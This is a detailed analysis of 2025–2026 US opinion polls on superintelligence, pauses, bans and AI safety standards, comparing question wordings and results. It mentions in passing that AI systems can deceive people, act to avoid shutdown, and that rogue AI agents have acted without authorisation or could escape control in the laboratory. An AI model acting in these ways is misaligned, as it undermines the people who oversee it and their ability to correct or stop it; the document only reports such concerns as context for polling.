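- The quiz gives points for believing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid shutdown. Those answers are correct, but they are also reasons to fear superintelligence, so people who worry about AI have a head start. Two items out of 16 can't explain the whole gap, though they can lift someone from 11 correct answers to 12 and into the high group.
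- High scorers are older. Some 47% of them are 55 or over, while 36% of low scorers are under 35, and opposition to superhuman AI also skews old.
- The low group probably contains people who were barely reading. On a six-point answer scale where two answers count as "good", random clicking gives 33%. Low scorers rated nearly every benefit *and* every risk closer to that figure than high scorers did. For example, 48% of them called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 79% of high scorers.

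By contrast, self-reported expertise was higher among people who were bought in to superhuman AI. Of these, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 42% used AI tools daily. Of those who were not bought in, 55% said they had no knowledge or only a basic understanding, and 27% had never used an AI tool. People do exaggerate their expertise, but they are less likely to be wrong about whether they use AI daily. The survey seems to show that people who can describe AI accurately are warier of it while people who use it daily are keener on it, so either group could claim to be better informed.

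### Where the controllable tools are missing

The institute presented the survey results as support for an alternative to superintelligence when it published them. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, who said that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, and that racing toward smarter-than-human AI is "wildly out of step with what the public wants". Aguirre added that the companies had never asked humanity whether it approved, but the institute had.

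None of the survey questions that Bryson Gillette reports offered Americans controllable tools as an alternative to superhuman AI. Respondents could say how fast expert-level and superhuman AI should be developed, under what rules, and who should decide, but not whether they would rather have specialized medical AI without superintelligence. The closest evidence is that 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. This shows only that they want the cures, and a company that promises cures from superintelligence could cite it equally well.

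To test the institute's position, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still choose controllable AI tools over superintelligence if that meant getting some cures later or not at all. The institute would say people don't have to make that sacrifice because tools can deliver most of the benefits, but that is a claim about technology, which public polling can't settle.

### Two claims about the survey

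The institute's summary concludes that the public's preferences send "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to "advance cautiously and responsibly, educate broadly", and involve trusted scientific institutions. The survey supports that well, with 73% for slow, heavily regulated development and 12% against. Its support for prohibition is much weaker, since only 30% would rule out superhuman AI altogether and the survey did not present the drawbacks of any option. "Mandate" also suggests that people care enough to hold politicians to it, and the evidence for that is weak. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

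The institute also says that, to its knowledge, this was the first large public survey specifically on US attitudes toward developing AGI and superintelligence, which is true only on a narrow reading. The AIMS survey had asked Americans about banning smarter-than-human AI two years earlier, and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* uses the term "artificial superintelligence" in describing their forecasts. GovAI had asked about developing machines that outperform humans at most work in 2018, and its *Appendix C* gives a sample of 2,000, the same size as Bryson Gillette's.

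The institute's own earlier survey, *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark 2017), reports how 14,866 visitors to its website answered the question "Do you want superintelligence?" The respondents volunteered, many presumably because they had read Tegmark's book, so they are not a representative sample of any wider group. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey seems new in that it described expert-level and superhuman AI separately and at length, then asked the same question about both.

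### The February 2026 poll on AI principles

The institute's next poll accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of principles that a coalition of conservatives, progressives, labor unions and faith groups announced in March 2026. The newspaper Dawn counted 34 principles under five themes. Pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters about all 34 on February 19 and 20, with a reported margin of error of 4.7 points. *AI Principles* (2026) gives the exact wording and results.

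The poll began with six pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 77% chose the statement that AI must stay under human control and have a dependable off-switch, while 11% chose the one that AI should run with more independence "because speed and scale matter". This pair comes closer to offering controllable AI as an alternative than anything in the 2025 survey. Each statement gives reasons, and some people in the industry hold the second view. But neither statement mentions superintelligence, so a voter could choose human control and still expect companies to build superintelligence with an off-switch.

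The last pair of statements combined all the issues. Statement A called for human control of AI, protection for children, privacy rights, corporate liability and no concentration of power. 80% of voters chose it, while 10% chose a statement supporting fast, lightly regulated progress. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls this "a clear public mandate". Support crossed party lines, with 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's choosing Statement A. But a voter who cared only about children and chatbots also had reason to choose it, so the 80% can't be attributed to any one part of the statement.

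In the next block, voters rated their agreement with each principle, including one on superintelligence. The item in *AI Principles* repeats the Statement's conditional prohibition almost word for word, but replaces "strong public buy-in" with "strong public support". Of the voters, 45% strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed, which gives the 69% total that the institute highlights. Another 24% were not sure and 9% disagreed.

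This question measures support for the conditional prohibition more directly than the 2025 survey did, although people who want superintelligence never built would probably agree with it too. Agreement outnumbered disagreement by more than seven to one, even with a "not sure" option available. However, the question's placement favored agreement, because voters had just read six pairs of statements, several about human control, and 83% and 85% had then agreed with two principles about humans staying in charge of AI. The survey also did not define superintelligence.

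Only three of the 34 principles drew less agreement than the prohibition. It ranked last among the seven items on keeping humans in charge, 7 points below the next lowest.

Fatigue doesn't explain this, because the prohibition was the third item on the list. Voters did tire later. The declaration states twice that AI companies must represent their systems honestly, and the poll asked about this principle both times in identical words. Agreement fell from 83% the first time to 76% the second, 26 items later, while disagreement rose from 3% to 11%. By then, about 8% of voters were strongly disagreeing with almost everything, including the principle that companies must not exploit children.

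In the final question, which may be the most useful in the poll, voters saw two principles at a time and were asked which they supported more. The principles' scores average 50%, as expected if each score is the share of match-ups that a principle won.

| Principle | Share of match-ups won |
|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 70% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 69% |
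| AI must not self-replicate, self-improve on its own, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 61% |
| Powerful AI must have a way for operators to shut it down | 60% |
| **No superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support** | **43%** |
| Decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support | 30% |

The prohibition placed 26th out of 33, with the duplicate principle counted once. Voters who chose another principle over it may still have supported it, since they had to pick one even if they supported both. But in this format a principle gains nothing from being easy to agree with, and voters ranked principles about control over AI in general, and about a few specific dangers, well ahead of a rule about superintelligence. The institute's summary includes the 69% figure but not the match-ups.

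A campaigner could plausibly reply that voters did in effect choose to prohibit superintelligence, because a ban on AI that improves itself or resists shutdown would rule out most routes to it. If so, the word "superintelligence" is a poor way to win support for the policy.

### Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey

Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026, about a year after the first survey. Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it. The same firm found 64% in 2025, but these results don't necessarily show that opposition fell by 6 points or, with the February poll in between, that it rose and then fell.

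| Survey | Who answered | What they responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should proceed, after a long description | 64% never, or only after confirmation |
| *AI Principles*, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | A statement in favor of conditional prohibition, with no definition | 69% agree |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI, with a short definition | 58% oppose |

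The drop from 64% to 58% is probably too large to be due to chance alone, since the two samples' margins of error combine to about 4 points by the simple formula. The difference in wording is a much more likely explanation than a change in public opinion. In 2025, someone who would welcome superintelligence once it was confirmed safe could choose that answer, and counted toward the 64%. In 2026, someone with that view had to decide whether it amounted to opposing companies that build superintelligence. Some would say yes, and others would say no or that they weren't sure.

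For that reason, opposition may even have risen despite the lower figure. Plain opposition is a stronger position than "only after confirming", and just 30% took the strongest position, "never", in 2025. If 50% opposed companies building superintelligence that autumn, then 58% is an increase, but nobody asked that question then. The change from all adults to registered voters and the shorter definition add more uncertainty. Bryson Gillette could find out whether opinion has changed by asking a new sample of adults its 2025 question, preceded by the same descriptions.

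## Polls that make voters choose between a ban, safety standards and no rules

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and mandatory safety standards, and separately between a ban and no regulation. Comparing the two results helps show whether people who support a ban want it above everything else or only prefer it to doing nothing. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation, with 63% choosing it, but they preferred safety standards to the ban, which only 21% chose in that pairing. The standards already included keeping AI under human control, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem about whether voters would let companies build superintelligence.

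### The three pairings

The exact wording matters here. In its toplines, the AI Policy Institute describes the options as follows:

- **No regulation.** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements. Users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that produce the models would face no additional rules.
- **Mandatory standards**, which voters saw under the label "regulatory guardrails". Companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. Those measures would have to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and keep AI from escaping human control.
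- **A ban.** Building systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would be illegal for the time being, until further research proved that they would be safe.

Voters saw two of these at a time and could also answer "not sure". The institute had used almost the same wording in January, when it polled 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts (AI Policy Institute, *Generic Toplines*, 2026).

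| Pairing | June 2026, national | January 2026, ten House districts |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 81% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 22% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 62% to 20% |

No figure differs by more than 3 points between the two polls. A February poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races also found 81% for standards and 6% for no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). The ranking of the three options is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the same institute ran all three polls on web panels, so any flaw in the wording or the panels would affect them all.

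One such flaw is that "no regulation" is a weak alternative. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but these pairings contain no counterargument. The no-regulation option doesn't mention faster innovation or staying ahead of China, and its most specific detail is that companies would escape responsibility, which few people would find attractive.

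Lighter approaches did better elsewhere in the June survey, where they offered voters more. When the alternative was to help American companies develop AI quickly, 19% chose it and 69% chose more safety review. When the alternative was to let companies set and check their own safety standards, 24% chose it and 62% wanted the government to lead. Oversight still won easily, but by 50 and 38 points rather than 70. Support for the ban, at 63%, was probably also higher because the alternative was weak. The institute did not pair the ban with company-led standards or any other light form of oversight.

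### The same ban and the same voters

The ban was temporary both when paired with safety standards and when paired with no regulation. Its text differed only at the very end, where "these systems" became "these more powerful models". But the institute's report calls the ban "outright" in the first pairing and "explicitly temporary" in the second, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that voters rejected a permanent ban and accepted a temporary one.

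The order of the options also changed between questions. The toplines list the ban second when it is paired with no regulation and first when it is paired with safety standards, and in all three pairings the option listed second won. If the survey software didn't shuffle the options, their order may have moved the results by a few points, but it is very unlikely to have moved them by 42.

All 1,007 respondents answered each pairing, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which breaks down the answers by group. At least 42% of voters must therefore have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over safety standards. The report says that the institute used split-sample experiments for some topics, but these pairings were not among them, so a difference between two groups of respondents can't explain the result.

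Each answer may have influenced the next. If the interviews followed the order of the toplines, voters chose first between standards and no regulation, and then between a ban and no regulation. Some of them probably picked the ban because it was the closest remaining option to standards. A split-sample experiment would show how much support the ban gets from people who have not just been asked about standards.

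### How voters rank the three options

Safety standards beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beat no regulation, so voters as a whole ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A single order like this isn't guaranteed, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

The same figures give a rough idea of how individual voters rank the options. Suppose that everyone sees standards as the middle position, less strict than a ban and stricter than no regulation. Then the 21% who chose a ban over standards also chose it over no regulation. The other supporters of the ban in that pairing must like standards even more:

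63% − 21% = 42%

Similarly, the 17% who chose no regulation over a ban include the 8% who also chose it over standards. The other 9% put standards first and a ban last.

| Order of preference | Estimated share of voters |
|---|---|
| Ban, standards, no regulation | 21% |
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 42% |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 9% |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 8% |
| No complete order | about 20% |

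The estimate depends on voters being consistent, and people who click through a web survey often aren't. Still, it shows where supporters of a ban and supporters of standards disagree. Both sides can claim the 42% of voters in the second row, who want standards most but would rather have a ban than no rules.

### Data centers as a cleaner comparison

Later in the survey, the institute ran the same kind of test on local data centers, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. The ban was worded identically each time and barred anyone from building new data centers in the voter's community. Both alternatives explicitly allowed companies to build them but set different rules for the AI inside. Voters therefore knew that rejecting the ban meant accepting new data centers. In the pairings on AI itself, by contrast, the standards option never stated that companies would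 go on to build more powerful systems.

Against data centers with no AI-specific rules, the ban won by 57% to 21%. Against data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements, it lost by 38% to 47%. (The regulated option also promised job protections such as retraining, so some voters may have switched for that reason rather than for safety.)

Support for the ban on data centers fell 19 points when pollsters offered a regulated alternative, less than half the drop for the ban on more powerful AI. The data center ban kept two-thirds of its support, while the AI ban kept only one-third. The likely reason is that many people object to the data centers themselves, because of noise or electricity bills for instance, and rules for AI models don't address those problems. Voters abandon a ban when the alternative seems to address what bothered them, as standards apparently did for most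 supporters of the AI ban.

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates support for regulated data centers when it reports "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". A majority of voters, 73%, chose a regulated data center when the only alternative was one without rules. When they could also choose a ban, 47% chose the regulated data center. Democrats split evenly between the two, at 44% each, and women narrowly preferred the ban, by 43% to 40%.

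The report's claim that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a regulated data center has the same problem, because those figures come from the pairing in which both options allowed one.

### Whether 82% and 21% conflict

Before the pairings, the same voters responded to statements about keeping AI under control. The most popular was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems; 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Agreement was 88% among Democrats, 86% among independents and 83% among Republicans.

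The statement doesn't define "off switch". The institute's report describes three layers of control that the term could cover: limiting access to specialized chips, restricting a model that is already running, and cutting a data center's power or network connection. A voter who imagines a plug in the wall and one who imagines government licenses for chips would both agree with the statement. An off switch is also compatible with building superintelligence, so the 86% is weak evidence of whether voters want superintelligence prohibited.

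The statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control is a different matter, because a law to that effect would be a conditional prohibition. In the June survey, 82% agreed with it, yet only 21% chose a ban over standards. The smallest possible overlap between the voters who agreed and the voters who chose standards is

82% + 66% − 100% = 48%

so about half of all voters, at least, accepted the condition and then passed over a ban. Acquiescence may account for some of them. But a voter could hold both positions without contradiction.

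The two questions cover different systems. The ban would stop even a slightly better chatbot that nobody considers smarter than humans. A voter who wants next year's medical software but doesn't want superintelligence should agree with the statement and reject the ban.

The standards option also included much of what was in the statement, since it required companies to prevent AI from evading human control. Read literally, this requirement means that a company that can't control a system can't meet the standards. A voter who had just agreed that control must come first had a good reason to pick this option, and might well have seen it as the same policy without the word "ban".

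It might not amount to the same policy, though. Voters weren't told what would happen to a company that tried to meet the standards and failed, or whether the requirements would apply before a system was built or only before its release. The timing is critical to campaigners against superintelligence, because they fear that such a system could escape control while still in the laboratory.

The options clearly differ in the burden of proof. Under the ban, more powerful systems are illegal until research shows they would be safe, while under standards they are legal as long as companies take the required measures. Two-thirds of voters preferred standards for advanced AI in general. They might still want superintelligence banned until research shows it would be safe, and the 82% is weak evidence that they do.

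Other answers suggest that many voters like the idea of approval in advance. Respondents favored mandatory government review of companies' most advanced models before release over voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. They also favored a formal review process, which the question compared to the one for new drugs, over light-touch oversight, by 68% to 20%. Drug regulation is a conditional prohibition, since a company can't sell a drug until the regulator approves it. But it restricts sales rather than research, and the question did not specify whether the government could refuse to approve an AI model.

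Support for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence is probably well above 21%, because the ban in the pairing was far broader, and below 82%, because the statement came with no argument against it.

### A ban or rules

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% for a ban as mainly "a refusal of the unregulated alternative". It is blunter on its website: "What voters decline is the unregulated option." Its earlier publicity suggested a different reading, since in 2023 it promoted the finding that 63% of Americans wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence.

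The age breakdown gives the institute's reading some support that its report doesn't mention. Among voters aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The older group was also more likely to choose a ban over no regulation, by 74% to 64%. When the alternative was safety standards, 21% of the older group and 24% of the younger group chose the ban, which is no real difference in samples of this size. Greater worry seems to have made people keener to avoid having no rules, but no more likely to prefer a ban to standards.

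Education mattered more. A quarter of voters without a college degree preferred the ban to standards, compared with 13% of graduates. Graduates may have more faith in regulators, or they may have read the long standards option more carefully, but the survey doesn't show which.

Campaigners can answer that "ban" is the wrong name for what they want. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal in the Statement on Superintelligence is "not a ban or even a moratorium" in the usual sense. If a conditional prohibition is a strict safety standard, people who chose standards in June did not reject it, and many of them would support it.

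The February poll on the Pro-Human AI Declaration offers some evidence for this. *AI Principles* reports that the conditional prohibition of superintelligence won 43% of its match-ups with other principles, while the principle of independent safety standards for AI development won 46%. Agreement was also close, at 69% and 72%. These scores suggest that a direct contest between the two would have been nearly even, whereas in June standards beat the ban by three to one.

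The most likely reason for the difference is that the February principle applied only to superintelligence, while the June ban applied to every more powerful system. The February version of standards was also vaguer and included no guarantee about bioweapons or human control.

The institute seems to be right that voters prefer safety standards to the ban it tested, since only about one in five would rather freeze AI at its current level than regulate it. That result doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence alone, which could have much more support. The institute's headline that voters prefer standards to "an outright ban" obscures this distinction.

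Campaigners could also argue that the realistic choice is between a ban and no regulation. Mousicos reported in late October 2026 that Congress had passed no federal laws on AI, so voters who want standards don't have them. If a bill to ban more powerful AI came to a vote with no alternative, the June results suggest that the public would support it by more than three to one. But that support would be fragile, because an opponent could propose mandatory standards instead, which most of the bill's supporters would prefer.

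Legislation can combine a ban with regulation. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of AI, according to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The 68% support reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) is close to the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation. The article appeared nearly two weeks before the lawmakers unveiled the bill, so the people polled must have been judging a description of it. A figure for the whole bill also can't show how many would have been content with a new regulator and no ban.

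### The choice that pollsters have not offered

Campaigners ask the public to choose between controllable AI and superintelligence, but none of the June pairings offers that choice or even mentions superintelligence. Hardin quotes Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, who wants companies to develop powerful tools quickly to cure diseases, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans. Most defenders of superintelligence would reply that companies can build it safely under good rules, and few would argue for no rules. A fair test would therefore ask voters to choose between limited tools without superintelligence and superintelligence built under mandatory standards.

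No published poll appears to have asked this. Several come near it, but most of them set caution against haste:

- The Fox News question that Balara describes offered only careful or rapid development. Someone who favors superintelligence could choose careful development and mean it.
- In July 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible, in an AI Policy Institute poll that Public Citizen lists. The word "controlled" described the approach to releasing AI, which meant holding back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. It didn't describe what kind of AI companies should build.
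- In September 2026, a CBS News poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. That concerns AI as a whole, so it can't separate tools from superintelligence.

*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, reports that 64% would not build superhuman AI now. That figure doesn't measure support for controllable AI either, because respondents were not offered controllable tools as an answer.

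In the June survey, voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative, so attaching standards to superintelligence could make it acceptable to many of them, but only if they believed the standards could succeed. In Bryson Gillette's September 2026 survey, 61% of registered voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and those voters have a reason to doubt any rule meant to control it. A pollster could measure how much this doubt matters by giving half the sample the choice with no added information, and telling the other half that experts disagree about whether the standards would work.

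## Polls by universities, news organisations and research centres

Pollsters that don't campaign on superintelligence find about as much worry about AI as the advocacy groups do, and about as much demand for rules and human control. But they rarely ask about superintelligence. Their closest questions are about AI in general, where more Americans want to slow development than to stop it.

### The news before the autumn polls

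Politico, CBS News, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac University all published polls on AI between September 16 and October 8, 2026, after alarming news about the technology. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an essay urging the top American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Quinnipiac University's release also mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves and act in ways nobody authorized.

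President Trump opposed a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that he was concerned China would gain an advantage.

Respondents in these polls may therefore have heard the heads of AI companies ask for what the pollsters were asking about. About half of the adults in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

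### Stop, slow down or carry on

The Quinnipiac University Poll offered adults four options for the pace of AI development. Of those polled, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

The London firm Public First ran a poll for Politico online from September 13 to 15 with 2,064 adults. The Express Tribune reports that 48% said AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. About a fifth took neither side.

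Support for a pause in Politico's poll was 18 points higher than support for a stop in Quinnipiac's about two weeks later. The difference is more likely to come from the answer options than from a change in opinion over so short a time. People who wanted slower development could say so in Quinnipiac's poll, but in Politico's they had to choose between pausing and continuing or take neither side. The phrase "good enough" also makes a pause sound painless, since people would keep the AI they already have.

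The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute found 64% support for an immediate pause, but respondents rated that policy by itself. Elsewhere, support for halting AI was 48% when the alternative was continued development and 30% when slowing down was an option. These are different surveys with different wordings, so the gaps between the figures are approximate. Still, support would probably fall below 64% once a politician proposed something milder.

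A CBS News poll in September also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about AI's scientific advances. This might explain why they prefer slowing AI, since stopping it would mean giving up those advances.

Public First reported a margin of error of 2.2 points for Politico's poll, but this figure, like Bryson Gillette's, seems to leave out the effect of weighting. CBS News (2026) reported 2.7 points for a May poll of the same size. A 17-point lead for a pause is well outside either margin.

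### Two groups of 30%

Quinnipiac's 30% equals the share in the 2025 advocacy survey who said that superhuman AI should never be developed. The two groups hold different positions, so the matching figures do not confirm each other.

Respondents who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll were choosing a temporary halt, so their answer is closer in form to that of the 34% in the advocacy survey who would allow superhuman AI only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Quinnipiac's condition requires only an evaluation, though, whatever the result. A company that thoroughly evaluated its model and found it dangerous would have met that condition but not the advocacy survey's.

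The questions also cover different technology. "Powerful AI systems" could include the chatbots that people use at work, and some respondents would hesitate to stop those from improving, whereas the advocacy survey's 30% and 34% are for superhuman AI only. Quinnipiac also asked only about companies in the United States. Someone worried about China might reject a halt for American companies but accept one that applied to everybody.

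Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, but the advocacy survey's main question did not. Many of Quinnipiac's 47% would presumably have picked "only after confirming" in the advocacy survey, since it was the moderate-sounding way to object. The gap between the advocacy survey's total of 64% and Quinnipiac's 30% therefore doesn't show that the advocacy survey exaggerated opposition.

If both samples represent the same public, and opinion didn't change much in the year between them, the figures can be combined:

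64% − 30% = 34%

By this calculation, at least about a third of adults would refuse to let anyone build superhuman AI under present conditions but wouldn't choose to stop powerful AI. Campaigners draw roughly this distinction when they say they oppose superintelligence but not AI. The calculation is only suggestive because it compares answers from different people to different questions. A pollster would have to ask one sample both questions to find out whether that many people hold both views.

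### "Too fast"

The most common question in independent polls is whether AI is moving too fast. Four pollsters asked it in 2026 and got almost the same answer.

| Pollster and date | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, early 2026 | Registered voters | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| The Economist and YouGov, May 29–June 1 | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
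| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The figures come from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and Ortutay and Sanders. The question wording varied slightly, and Fox asked about the *use* of AI rather than its development. Pew and AP-NORC recruit respondents at random, while YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the agreement between them is good evidence that the result isn't due to how respondents were recruited.

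The share of people who think AI is developing too fast seems to have grown since 2023, when it was 49% in the AIMS survey, with 30% saying the pace was fine and 19% uncertain. Pew's 2026 question is the best comparison because a similar share of its respondents, 16%, were unsure. "Too fast" is 14 points higher in Pew's poll, mostly because a smaller share were content with the pace.

Democrats and Republicans agree less about the pace of AI development than about control. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a high priority. In early June, YouGov had found a smaller gap on pace, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answering "too quickly". The gap may have widened because Republicans moved toward Trump's position after he argued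 against a slowdown. Politico's poll fits that explanation, since 58% of Kamala Harris's voters and 44% of Trump's wanted a pause. But the June and September figures come from different pollsters, and party subgroups have large margins of error. The gap also isn't new, since Fox News found at the start of the year that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to answer "too quickly".

People can think AI is moving "too fast" for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who worries most about AI taking jobs, including his own. He imagines self-driving trucks running around the clock. A self-driving truck is a controllable tool by almost any definition, because it is built for one purpose and kept to it. A ban on superintelligence therefore might not help Theusch, though slowing AI down would.

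Questions that ask people to choose between care and speed also produce consistent results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that slows progress, while 23% preferred rapid advances. The Fox News poll of December 2025, which Balara describes, split roughly 80 to 20 in favour of care. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 81% said safety matters more than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% said the reverse. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, got a similar result on this question in 2023, when 82% preferred going slowly and deliberately.

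### Rules, and who would enforce them

Independent pollsters also confirm that most Americans want more regulation, though the size of the majority depends on how much the question demands.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of respondents said guardrails for AI were important, including 74% who called them very important. Almost any rule could count as a guardrail, so this is easy to endorse. The poll's question about independent safety standards, which 86% supported and 9% opposed, is more informative because it mentioned that the standards might slow development. Interviewers apparently read the questions aloud, since the results include answers that people volunteered, but a tendency to agree with whatever is asked can't explain a 77-point lead.

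*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent. Because the question named the issue for respondents, it measures which way voters lean better than how much they care.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The center used a probability panel and asked another 1,320 people its core AI questions that summer (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Few other survey series on AI recruit respondents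 randomly and repeat the same wording.

The smallest majority for regulation came from a question that gave a reason for each option. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, got almost the same split in June, 62% to 24%, when it offered voters a similar choice, between government-led safety standards and letting companies set their own.

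AP-NORC asked how important several goals should be to the US government. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People could rate every goal highly, so the order is more informative than the percentages. Human control came about 30 points ahead of innovation, which supports the Future of Life Institute's February finding that 77% preferred human control and a dependable off-switch.

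Americans have little confidence in the people who would impose this control. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Trump's handling of AI had 31% approval. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. MAGA supporters were more confident than most, with 57% trusting the government to do it, presumably because their own side was in charge.

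In a Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much" and 3% said they had a lot.

Under a conditional prohibition, many people may reject an announcement from the companies or the government that superintelligence is now safe. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), government regulators still ranked above technology companies as the ones who should determine how advanced AI develops. People evidently prefer regulators to the companies even if they don't expect regulators to do the job well.

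### How many expect the worst

Questions about human extinction produce very different numbers, and it's worth checking what each one measures before quoting it.

| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
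| Politico, same question | The risk is "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| The Argument, in Jain, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

People can sensibly be concerned about something they consider unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everybody should be very concerned, and would count toward Quinnipiac's 73% but not toward the 27% in The Argument magazine's poll. That poll also came before September's warnings, which may explain some of the difference.

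Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "terrified", which overstates the findings of the poll behind it. Politico found that 17% considered the destruction of humanity almost certain, while 22% saw little or no risk. Still, between a quarter and 40% of adults, many of whom use AI, seem to treat extinction as a serious prospect, depending on the threshold used.

### Opinion soured before September

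Quinnipiac University has repeated several questions word for word, which measures change better than comparing results from different pollsters. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports the March 2026 results alongside those from April 2025.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
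| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |

Pessimism about jobs rose most, while demand for regulation rose least, partly because it was already high. None of these questions is about AI escaping control, so the trend can't show whether that fear grew.

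Some of the change came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or more good in their lives fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Yet the share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI did not grow; it was 47% in 2025 and 45% a year later.

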